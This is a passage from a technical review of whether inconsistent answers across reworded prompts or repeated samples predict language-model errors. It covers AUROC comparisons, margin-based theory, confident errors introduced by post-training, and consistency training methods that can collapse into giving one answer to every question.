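A different problem with C3 is that it subtracts ordinary run-to-run change. For a question with fixed options, C3 equals 1 − ½ Σ(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of each answer without and with the added sentences. Apart from the 1, this is the expression given earlier for the difference between agreement across wordings and agreement on an identical prompt. The subtraction makes sense for a tester who wants to isolate the effect of the wording, but a warning signal ought to keep run-to-run change because it is a sign that the model is unsure.

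If a model picks evenly between two options, with or without the added sentence, then p equals q and C3 is 1, its highest possible value, even though the model is guessing. A model that gave 60 different answers to a factual question would also score 1. These scores are hard to reconcile with C3's strong result on SimpleQA, where most models don't know most of the answers.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which takes the average agreement between answers given with and without the added sentences. This version does not reward guessing, and its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.813, still above the 0.792 of repeat sampling, so it supports adding context better than the headline figures do. Replacing the neutral sentence with random web text gave 0.801 with the original version of C3, so the content of the addition may not matter much. C3 used 60 answers per question, but Wu and colleagues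 don't state how many the other signals used. Since AUROC rose with the number of answers in the experiments of Cox and colleagues, some of C3's advantage may come from using more answers.

Even if all the figures are right, the two studies did not run the same comparison. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the single wording was a randomly chosen paraphrase, so a bad paraphrase could lower either method's score. Wu and colleagues used the original wording for repeat sampling, so only the paraphrase method was affected when a rewrite changed the meaning, and they blame such changes for its poor results. They also count a question as correct if the model gets it right in at least half of its repeated trials. If those trials used the original wording, as seems likely, then repeat sampling measured the same set of answers that was graded for correctness, while paraphrasing measured answers to other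 prompts.

Each team also ran all the baselines itself and found that its own method performed best. The comparison by Cox and colleagues is cleaner because it holds the number of answers constant, and it suggests that rewording the prompt adds roughly three to six points of AUROC for chat models. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and none of these studies shows whether the advantage holds for current models.

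### Repeating the question on newer models

Some recent evidence comes from repeating prompts without rewording them, but it still shows how well changing answers predict errors in newer models. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked four models each of 130 prompts five times and computed the entropy of the answers. The AUROC for predicting errors from this entropy was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few mistakes on these prompts, so its figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77.

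The AUROC varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 0.680 on school mathematics problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, but 0.963 on instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. The last figure should not count for much, because the program recorded only whether those outputs followed the instruction and so measured variation in grades rather than in answers. A tester who can grade outputs automatically does not need a warning signal. The figures of 0.66 to 0.68 better indicate how well variation among five repeated answers predicts errors on ordinary questions.

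### What a moderate signal can and cannot catch

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. When a tester rewords the questions, the model changes its answer on 40% of the ones it got wrong and 15% of the ones it got right.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Right | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 40% | 15% | 20% |

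The signal is informative. Checking the 200 answers that changed would find 80 errors, while checking 200 answers at random would find about 40. Withholding every answer that changed would raise accuracy from 80% overall to 85% on the remaining answers. But 60% of the withheld answers, 120 in all, would be right, and the signal would still miss 120 of the 200 errors.

The AUROC here is 0.625. For a signal that takes only two values, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates at which wrong and right answers change, or 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.15)/2. AUROCs in the low 0.60s, which several of the studies above report, therefore correspond to a signal that misses many wrong answers.

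The value of a flag also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a better model gets only 40 of the 1,000 questions wrong and its answers change at the same rates. Then 16 wrong answers and 144 right ones change, so only 10% of the flagged answers are errors. The AUROC is still 0.625 because it doesn't depend on the number of errors.

Real agents give similar figures. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search function. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, without changing the question, and counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

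| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUROC of best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 |

Claude's AUROC and the share of its errors that the signal would miss are both almost the same as in the invented example. About 61% of Claude's errors fell on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's.

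Mehta also tested having models answer only when three runs agreed. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1%, but it answered just 55% of the questions. Claude and Llama improved to a similar level, while Gemini barely gained, going from 72.2% to 73.4%. Answering every question with the majority answer of the three runs added two points at most, so disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding which questions to skip than for finding the right answers.

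### Are changing answers just a sign of hard questions?

Hard questions may plausibly cause both errors and changing answers. If so, the two would occur together even if a changed answer were a sign only that the question was hard. In another invented set, 500 questions are easy and 500 are hard. The model gets 10% of the easy questions wrong and changes its answer on 10% of them, and for the hard questions both figures are 50%. Within each group, a changed answer is no more likely to be wrong than a stable one.

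Across the whole set, 300 answers change, 50 on easy questions and 250 on hard ones. Of these, 5 + 125 = 130 (43%) are wrong, compared with 45 + 125 = 170 (24%) of the 700 stable answers. Answer changes look useful for predicting errors on the mixed set, but they have no predictive value on a set of only easy or only hard questions.

Mehta checked for this by sorting his questions by the average accuracy of the four agents. On the 132 easy questions, Gemini, Llama and GPT-5 were more accurate where they behaved consistently, by 16.5, 11.2 and 6.8 points respectively. Claude was 0.5 points less accurate where it behaved consistently, but it got more than 90% of the easy questions right either way. On the 32 questions of medium difficulty, all four agents were more accurate where they behaved consistently, by 7 to 34 points, but each comparison rests on only a few questions.

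On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four agents, so consistent runs were wrong more often. Part of this reversal came from the grading. The agents were consistent on 61 agent-question pairs, and the grader marked 52 of them wrong. Mehta estimates that about 30% of the 52 were right but written differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". A more lenient grading rule removed the reversal and left gaps of 9 to 16 points in the expected direction. The other 70% or so were errors that the agent made consistently.

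He also computed the correlation between the number of action sequences and correctness, with difficulty held constant. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and close to zero for Claude. So difficulty explains a large part of the link, and for Claude perhaps all of it. The adjustment probably overcorrects somewhat, because each agent's own accuracy counts toward the difficulty score. Holding difficulty constant therefore also removes some of the variation in accuracy that the signal is supposed to predict.

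A signal that finds hard questions can still help a company that doesn't know which of its customers' questions are hard. It is much less useful if the questions are all about equally difficult, or if something easier to measure, such as a question's length or topic, already identifies the hard ones. An AUROC from a mixed benchmark shouldn't be expected to hold on a narrow one.

### Are some changes legitimate?

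An answer can also change because the question allows more than one. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable. A model that alternates between them looks uncertain, but neither answer is an error. If the answer key lists only one of them, the grader will mark the other wrong.

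Rewording could make this worse than repeat sampling does, because a paraphraser often has to settle on one reading. "What do you call a word made from another word's letters?" allows only one of the two answers. A model that replies "anagram" to this version and "dyslexia" to the original has changed its answer without making a mistake, and the tester would have to notice that the paraphrase was narrower than the original question to recognize this.

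Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied six existing uncertainty signals, several of which compare repeated answers, to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They did not test rewording. On unambiguous questions, the error rate was low when the signal showed little uncertainty and high when it showed a lot, but on ambiguous questions it was similar either way. A program that accounted for each question's ambiguity predicted errors better, sometimes by more than ten points on a measure of how well a signal identifies answers to withhold. Predictions improved even when the program had to estimate the ambiguity itself.

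Earlier results on ambiguous questions conflict. The paper cites Tomov and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that signals based on consistency can perform close to chance on such questions. It also cites a 2025 study by a different Yang and colleagues, in which the consistency of a model's responses remained a reliable signal on questions with several answers, while the model's stated confidence did not.

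Ambiguity may help explain why rewording worked less well for Cox and colleagues on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. The AUROCs for GPT-3.5 were between 0.67 and 0.72 on Natural Questions and between 0.79 and 0.87 on TriviaQA. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, compared with over 50% in AmbigQA, a dataset that adds alternative answers to Natural Questions. TriviaQA and Natural Questions also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so ambiguity is at most part of the explanation. Still, a tester who includes ambiguous questions will probably underestimate how well changing answers predict errors on clear ones.

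## Why are wrong answers often unstable, and which ones are not?

Rewording a prompt shifts the score of every possible answer a little, which can change the model's choice when its top two answers are nearly tied but rarely when one is far ahead. If a model's wrong answers tend to be near ties and its right answers do not, the wrong ones will change more often. A wrong answer that is far ahead will usually stay the same, so comparing answers across rewordings is unlikely to expose it.

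### How a small lead becomes a changed answer

The lead, g, is the top answer's score minus the runner-up's. In the earlier example, A led B by 1 point, and after the rewording, B led by 0.2. Suppose that each rewording adds random noise to the lead, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The answer changes when the noise is below −g, which has probability Φ(−g/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

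| Lead, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that one rewording changes the answer | Chance that five wordings do not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the small shifts in scores that occur when engineers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. For small noise, the flip rate is about 0.4 times σ times the density of leads at zero. If 10% of questions have leads smaller than σ, about 4% of answers will flip. The flip rate therefore depends on how many questions are close to a tie, and a model whose typical lead grows may flip just as often as before.

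Janeiro and colleagues found a near tie in which a small model scored two almost identical answer options at −8.2 and −8.1, so a shift of 0.1 could change its choice.

An answer that changes when the prompt is reworded is more likely to be wrong only if wrong answers tend to have smaller leads over the alternatives than right ones. Suppose right answers lead by two standard deviations of the change that rewording causes, and wrong ones by one. A rewording then changes 2.3% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones. If both lead by the same amount, a change doesn't help predict errors. Wrong answers plausibly tend to have smaller leads, though not always. A model that has seen a fact stated many times should score it far above the alternatives, while one that has seen it once or never may score several answers about equally.

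*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests the assumption on a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the lead is small, predicted with an AUROC of 0.823 which answers would flip when the question was reworded. Setting aside the 20% of cases with the highest entropy cut the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and roughly halved the flip rate. Small leads were associated with both errors and flips, as the margin account requires.

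Those results come from a model that the researchers had already trained to flip less. Before that training, it flipped on 74% of questions and answered 78.7% correctly. Flipping is almost useless as a warning signal in a model that unstable, because even if every error had flipped, only 29% of the flips would have been errors, compared with 21% of all answers.

Large leads can also collapse. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that favored "yes" by 8.75 points when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but favored "no" by 0.625 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same. As a share of the two answers' combined probability, "yes" fell from 99.98% to 35%. One of the model's internal features rose from 0 to 268 between the two wordings. The case comes from a collection of flips, so it doesn't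 show how often this happens, but if shifts followed a bell curve with a typical size of a point or two, one this large would almost never occur.

### What the share of agreeing answers measures

Yang and colleagues used the margin idea to prove that agreement across rewordings can recover a model's hidden probabilities when there are two possible answers and decoding is deterministic.

1. The last layer of the model represents the question as a list of numbers, and the lead of A over B is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. If the average representation over all rewordings gives a lead of m, the softmax function gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m).
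2. Each rewording changes the representation and so adds noise to the lead. The model answers A whenever m plus the noise is above zero.
3. Suppose the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one but has slightly heavier tails, with a mean of 0 and a scale of 1. The chance that the noise exceeds −m is then exactly 1/(1 + e^−m).

The share of rewordings that produce A therefore equals the probability the model gives to A. With a lead of 2, both are 88%. Someone using a commercial service that returns only text could estimate this probability by counting how many rewordings produce A.

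The match depends on the scale of the noise. With a scale of 2, a lead of 2 would produce A in only 73% of rewordings, and with a scale of 0.5 it would do so in 98%. Yang and colleagues found that the noise was approximately logistic in 100 samples from Mistral 7B, using ARC-Challenge questions that the model had rewritten to be longer. Other models and other ways of rewording may behave differently.

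A bigger problem is that the model's probability for an answer isn't the chance that the answer is right. The proposition is meant to explain why agreement is well calibrated, but agreement can only be as well calibrated as the model's own probabilities. Yang and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which found that training on human feedback damages models' previously good calibration.

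Their second result adds random decoding as another source of noise, and the scales of the two sources combine into s = √(s₁² + s₂²). If p is the model's probability for A, the share of A answers is roughly 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/s. With p = 0.9 and s = 2, that gives 0.7. In this theory, rewording and random sampling both pull the share toward one half. Yang and colleagues therefore expect that repeated sampling could match rewording if the tester chose the right amount of randomness.

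### Why wrong answers scatter

Leads explain when an answer changes, but how much disagreement this produces also depends on how many wrong answers are available. Let θ be the share of wordings for which the model gets a question right. The table shows how often two wordings would receive the same answer, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options or, for open questions, never match.

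| Share of wordings answered correctly (θ) | Yes/no question | Four options | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

On open questions, a model's answers to different wordings agree less as the model does worse. A battle has one right date and hundreds of wrong ones, so a model that guesses will rarely give the same date twice. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so a model that is right in 20% of wordings has the same agreement rate as one that is right in 80%. On these questions, the rate measures only how far the answers are from an even split, so a model that is always wrong looks as reliable as one that is always right.

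This probably helps explain why, in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, agreement predicted errors better on SimpleQA, which has open questions, than on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the number of possible answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Real errors are not spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong option, and an open question can have one wrong answer that is far more familiar than the others. Wrong answers therefore agree more often than in the last two columns, and in the worst case an open question has, in effect, only one wrong answer, like a yes/no question.

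### Separating the effect of wording from the effect of the question

Srikanth and colleagues give a way to calculate how much of a model's inconsistency comes from wording. Their consistency formula from earlier, θ² + (1 − θ)², equals 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), because the model can get only the first of two wordings right or only the second, each with probability θ(1 − θ).

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. By the law of total variance, a model with accuracy a satisfies

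a(1 − a) = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ between questions.

The first term on the right is the variation due to wording, and the second is the variation due to some questions being harder for the model than others. At 80% accuracy, they add up to 0.16. In one of the two imaginary models described earlier, all of this variation comes from wording, and the consistency is 0.68. In the other, none of it does, so the consistency is 1 and the 20% of questions that the model gets wrong are wrong in every wording. On yes/no questions, comparing that model's answers across wordings therefore can't reveal any of its errors. Most models fall in between. For example, if a model always answers half the questions correctly and answers the other half correctly in 60% of wordings, the wording term is 0.12, so the consistency is 0.76 and wording accounts for three quarters of the variation.

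Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 commonsense problems with two possible answers, and checked every rewording by hand. In one problem, the model reads that a woman is throwing a bowling ball and is supposedly getting a strike. It then has to decide whether "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes the strike more or less likely.

On one part of the set, RoBERTa, a model based on BERT, had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 0.901. By the formula above, wording accounts for about 38% of the variation in its results. A small version of GPT-3 had a consistency of 0.880 on the same problems, but its accuracy was 51.3%, barely better than chance. Consistency alone would make the two models look almost equally good.

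Human rewordings changed the models' results more often than software rewordings did on three of the four parts of the set, and they also differed more from the originals. On the margin account, software rewordings probably add less noise, so a tester who relies on them will overcount stable errors. However, Srikanth and colleagues let their writers add small details, such as turning a discount into "10% with a coupon", so the human versions are looser than strict paraphrases.

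Answers may be unstable because models rely on giveaway words, which disappear when someone rewrites the text. To test this, researchers trained a model on only the final sentence of each problem, so that it could succeed only by finding such clues. The full models were also inconsistent on the problems that this restricted model got wrong. On one part of the set, they were less consistent on those problems (0.840) than on the others (about 0.910), so giveaway words can't be the main cause.

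### What training does to consistency

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, made models more consistent. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens. Accuracy and consistency both rose with more text, and consistency rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that, the share of variation due to wording stayed about the same, so consistency improved about as much as expected from the gains in accuracy.

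Finetuning, which trains a pretrained model on a specific task, had the opposite effect. Models that had seen 5% or less of the task's examples were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. They were right about half the time, so half of the questions have θ = 1 and half have θ = 0, which gives a consistency of 1. As the models saw more examples, they began to distinguish between problems, and their consistency fell while their accuracy rose. The paper leaves open whether consistency would recover with more examples.

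The barely finetuned models are an extreme case, in which one label leads by so much, regardless of the question, that no rewording can change the answer. A rise in consistency during training is therefore ambiguous without a measure of accuracy.

### Errors that stay the same

A stable error is a wrong answer that a model gives to every version of a question. In the margin account, it is a wrong answer with a large lead. Learned misconceptions are an obvious source, because pretraining teaches a model to predict text whether or not the text is true. A false claim that appears often and in many phrasings can therefore gain as large a lead as a true one. A model that has learned the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital would answer "Sydney" to both wordings of the earlier question.

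Faghih and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, give a rough upper limit on how common such stable errors might be. GPT-4.1 failed 23.7% of the questions in their original wording and 14.3% in every wording. Up to 60% of its original failures may therefore have persisted across all wordings, although some of these were refusals and others may have been different wrong answers.

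Another source of confident errors is post-training, in which developers train a pretrained model on example replies and then on judgments of which replies are better. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each model made between 38 and 104 such errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, a 10- to 35-fold increase. Two annotators reviewed 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements.

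The group then had two of the post-trained models answer 1,000 of these questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, a moderately random setting.

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors that persisted over the ten answers | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| Resampled answers that were correct | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| AUROC of agreement for confident errors against confident right answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

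Agreement among the ten answers was therefore almost useless for finding these errors. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced persistence to 44% and 50%, but the correct answer still appeared only 11% to 12% of the time.

These figures describe only confident errors, which made up about 5% to 16% of all errors by the five post-trained models. The AUROCs also compare only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, which removes most of the variation that agreement could detect. These results don't contradict the AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 that Arana and colleagues found for repeat sampling on commercial models, because those included unsure answers.

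The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one table, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% before post-training to 41.6% after it, but the results for the separate datasets imply a rise from about 36% to 48%. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether post-training made the model less accurate. The number of confident errors after post-training is 1,366 in one table and 1,630 in another. Every version of the figures shows a large increase, so the finding that confident errors increased is more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

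Huang and colleagues trace the increase to growing leads. Their clearest evidence comes from a Llama model whose developers published every stage of its post-training. Huang and colleagues measured the lead at the first token of the answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Average lead at first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 63 | 1.26 |
| After training on example replies | 258 | 1.47 |
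| After training on preferences | 621 | 1.78 |
| After training on checkable answers | 852 | 2.02 |

If rewording moved the lead with a standard deviation of 1 point at every stage, a typical answer's chance of changing would fall from about 10% to 2%, even though the model had learned nothing.

Preference training tends to widen the model's lead for one reply over another, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify a preference. The common method, direct preference optimization, shows the model pairs of a better and a worse reply and minimizes −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), Δ is how far training has moved the model toward the better reply, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss is −βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two replies apart.

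To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for ten passes over the preference data, with both the standard method and a version that caps Δ. By the eighth pass, the model made 2,409 confident errors with the standard method and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the cap prevented only 39 of 1,630 confident errors. These results support their explanation when training is prolonged, but suggest that the uncapped loss accounts for little of the increase after a single pass.

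### Does rewording catch errors that repeat sampling misses?

Rewording a question can expose errors caused by its original phrasing that repeat sampling can't. Suppose "yes" is right and leads by 2 points in most wordings, but "no" leads by 4 in the original. At a temperature of 1, the model will answer "no" to the original wording 98% of the time, so ten repeated answers will probably all agree, but it will answer "yes" to most rewordings. The theory in *Just rephrase it!* leaves this case out because it treats the noise from rewording and the noise from repeat sampling as both centered on the average lead across wordings. The noise from repeat sampling is actually centered on the lead in the wording the tester used.

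*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) warned early on that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. ChatGPT kept answering no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and offered false divisors, but it correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" The paper compared two checks, one that asked the same question ten times and one that asked ten rewordings once each. It used 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The researchers supplied a false answer to each question, and a check flagged it if most of the model's own answers contradicted it. The table gives the share of false answers that each check missed.

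| Model | Primes, same wording | Primes, reworded | Senators, same wording | Senators, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.8% | 6.8% | 70.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 | 61.7% | 8.9% | 81.6% | 38.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 73.1% | 9.7% | 80.8% | 33.7% |

Rewording caught far more false answers, but the questions were unusually favorable to it. The right answer was always "yes" in the first set, because every number was prime, and always "no" in the second, because no such senator existed. A model that replied "yes" to every reworded question about primes would have flagged every false answer without knowing anything about primes. Even so, in over a third of the senator cases, GPT-4 mostly supported the false claim after rewording.

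On open questions with real errors by GPT-3.5, the advantage was much smaller, with rewording raising the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on one dataset and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other. Yang and colleagues got mixed results with random decoding. On ARC-Challenge, adding synonyms raised the AUROC from 0.600 to 0.864 for Mistral 7B but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.687 for Llama 2 13B. Rewording therefore probably catches somewhat more errors than repeat sampling on ordinary questions, but not for every model.

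Rewording the prompt is less likely to expose the confident errors that post-training produces. Huang and colleagues repeated their prompts without rewording them, so nobody knows how many of those errors depend on phrasing. In their tests, the wrong answers led by more than 4 points in the final layers. If rewording moves the lead with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would reverse a 4-point lead only 2.3% of the time. Shifts as large as the one in the pleural effusion case would expose more of these errors, but the frequency of such shifts in text-only models is unknown.

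## Does training a model to agree with itself make it more accurate?

Training a language model to give the same answer to every version of a question makes it more accurate if the answer it already gives most often is usually right. If that answer is usually wrong, the model tends to become more consistent but not more accurate. In the worst case, it learns to give the same answer to every question.

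### Consistent answers without training

Changing how a question is asked can also make answers more consistent, without changing the model's parameters. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) compared several ways of asking multiple-choice questions. They tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions. Each four-option question appeared with its options in four different orders, and the flip rate is calculated from the answers to all four.

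The table gives accuracy and flip rate on MMLU for three of the models. In the two-stage methods, the model writes an answer without seeing the options. Then either the model or a simple program matches that answer to one of the options.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 81.8% / 20.3% | 74.3% / 31.2% | 59.1% / 54.7% |
| Reasoning, then letter | 89.1% / 13.1% | 75.3% / 33.8% | 65.6% / 53.3% |
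| Two stages, model matches | 81.6% / 12.6% | 68.5% / 31.8% | 59.4% / 49.4% |
| Two stages, program matches | 46.7% / 0% | 40.7% / 0% | 37.4% / 0% |

A change that improved accuracy or consistency often had little effect on the other. Reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points but hardly changed its flip rate. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on far fewer questions with the two-stage method, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

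The last method's answer can't flip when the options are reordered, because the model never sees them and the program ignores their order. But its accuracy fell by between 22 and 44 points across the four models and two benchmarks. The written answers probably shared too few words with the right option, so the program often picked a wrong one or none. When GPT-4.1 mini matched the same written answers itself, it got 81.6% right, so most of the errors came from the matching, and reordering the options would not reveal them.

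Showing the model the question with one option at a time, and having it rate each from 0 to 100, also removes any effect of option order. Accuracy rose in three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other five. One reason for the drops is that the models often gave several options the same score. For Qwen and Llama, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer was right on about a fifth of the MMLU questions. Another reason is that an option such as "all of the above" makes no sense on its own. On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, the method scored 12 to 23 points below the letter-only method.

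Hanna and Feng also asked each question in all four orders and took the most common answer. This worked better, raising accuracy in all eight combinations. The gains were 2.8 and 3.4 points for Llama and between 0.3 and 1.5 points for the other models. Several of these are small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that a model's most common answer is slightly more reliable than any single one.

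### Hiding the order of the options

Set-based prompting (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024, *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*) is an earlier method that changes how the model reads the prompt. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gets information about word order from a position code on each token and from a mask that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

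Set-based prompting changes both the positions and the mask. Suppose "What is the capital of Australia?" takes up positions 1 to 7 and each of the four cities is one token. Normally the cities would have positions 8 to 11. Under set-based prompting, all four have position 8, the text after them starts at position 9, and the mask hides the cities from one another. The network combines information from the tokens in a weighted sum, and the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The group proved that the model's output therefore cannot depend on the order of the options.

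The proof does not show that the output is right. If a model picks Canberra in two of the four orders, set-based prompting will make it pick Canberra in all four or in none. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that the method has a small effect on accuracy, usually within the range that reordering causes. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) treats the loss in accuracy as large enough to need fixing, and reports that further training on prompts in this format significantly improved accuracy.

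### Training the versions to match

In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) trained a model for consistency without showing it any correct answers. Their method, swarm distillation, puts an unlabeled example into several templates and trains the model to give similar answers to all of them. For an example x and two randomly chosen templates i and j, the loss is

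L = −Σ q(y | x, i) ln p(y | x, j), summed over the possible answers y.

Here q is the model's probability for each answer under template i, and p is its probability under template j. Training holds q fixed and moves p toward it. The probabilities under each template serve as targets for other templates and are also moved toward theirs.

For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one template and 0.4 under another. With the first as the target, the loss is −(0.9 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.6) = 0.88. If the second template's probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.33. But the first template is also trained toward the second, so the two probabilities tend to meet near their average of 0.65. The loss is calculated without the correct answer, so it would be the same whether that answer was "yes" or "no".

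Zhou and colleagues tested the method on T0, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on many other tasks phrased as prompts. They used 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. To get a single answer per question, they averaged the model's probabilities over all the templates. Accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points.

The largest gain in accuracy, from 64.6% to 75.2%, was on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had also used RTE to choose their training settings, so this result probably overstates the benefit of the training. On several other datasets, the model improved but stayed close to guessing. Its accuracy rose from 27.8% to 34.2% on HellaSwag, where it chooses among four continuations of a passage, and from 50.3% to 55.4% on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

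The group also ran a control that trained the model on each template using only that template's own predictions. Swarm distillation was more accurate than the control on 9 of the 11 datasets, so matching the templates to each other usually helped, though sometimes only slightly. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the control reached 82.3% and swarm distillation 82.7%.

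### How consistency training collapses

The loss is zero if the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 under every template for every question, so a model can minimize it without using the question's content.

When Zhou and colleagues adjusted all of T0's parameters and simply kept training, the model collapsed on almost all datasets. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 51.5% on StoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings to a story, and from 46.4% to 8.9% on CB, which has three possible labels. LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains only a small number of added parameters, prevented some of the collapses but not all. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy still dropped from 69.2% to 36.5%.

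*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When trained only to match its answers across paraphrases, the model began answering "Yes" to every question within the first pass over the data. Its answers were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell to chance because "yes" was the right answer to only half of the 158 test questions.

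The researchers fixed this by adding a second term to the loss that rewarded correct answers. The flip rate then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a set of X-ray questions from another source, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. This fix requires labels, which label-free consistency training is meant to avoid.

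### What Fleiss' kappa can and cannot detect

Zhou and colleagues wanted to stop training before a collapse without using any labels. They could not use the agreement rate, because it is highest when the model has collapsed, so they used Fleiss' kappa. It compares the agreement rate, P, with the agreement one would expect if the model picked labels at random in the proportions it actually uses, Pₑ:

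κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. Suppose that a model uses "yes" and "no" equally often and has an agreement rate of 0.80. Then Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. After more training, it answers "yes" 95% of the time and its agreement rate is 0.92. Now Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and κ = 0.015/0.095 = 0.16. Agreement has risen, but kappa has fallen sharply because nearly all of the agreement comes from saying "yes" so often. (If the model answers "yes" every time, kappa is 0/0 and has no value.)

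The group kept the version of the model from just before kappa began to decline steadily. This worked fairly well overall, and the average kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440. But kappa and accuracy didn't always move together, as the table shows.

| Dataset | Kappa before | Kappa after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.164 | 0.402 | 27.8% | 34.2% |
| COPA | 0.586 | 0.699 | 78.0% | 82.7% |
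| ANLI R1 | 0.221 | 0.145 | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| ANLI R2 | 0.189 | 0.156 | 33.7% | 37.9% |
| WSC | 0.255 | 0.462 | 69.2% | 58.3% |

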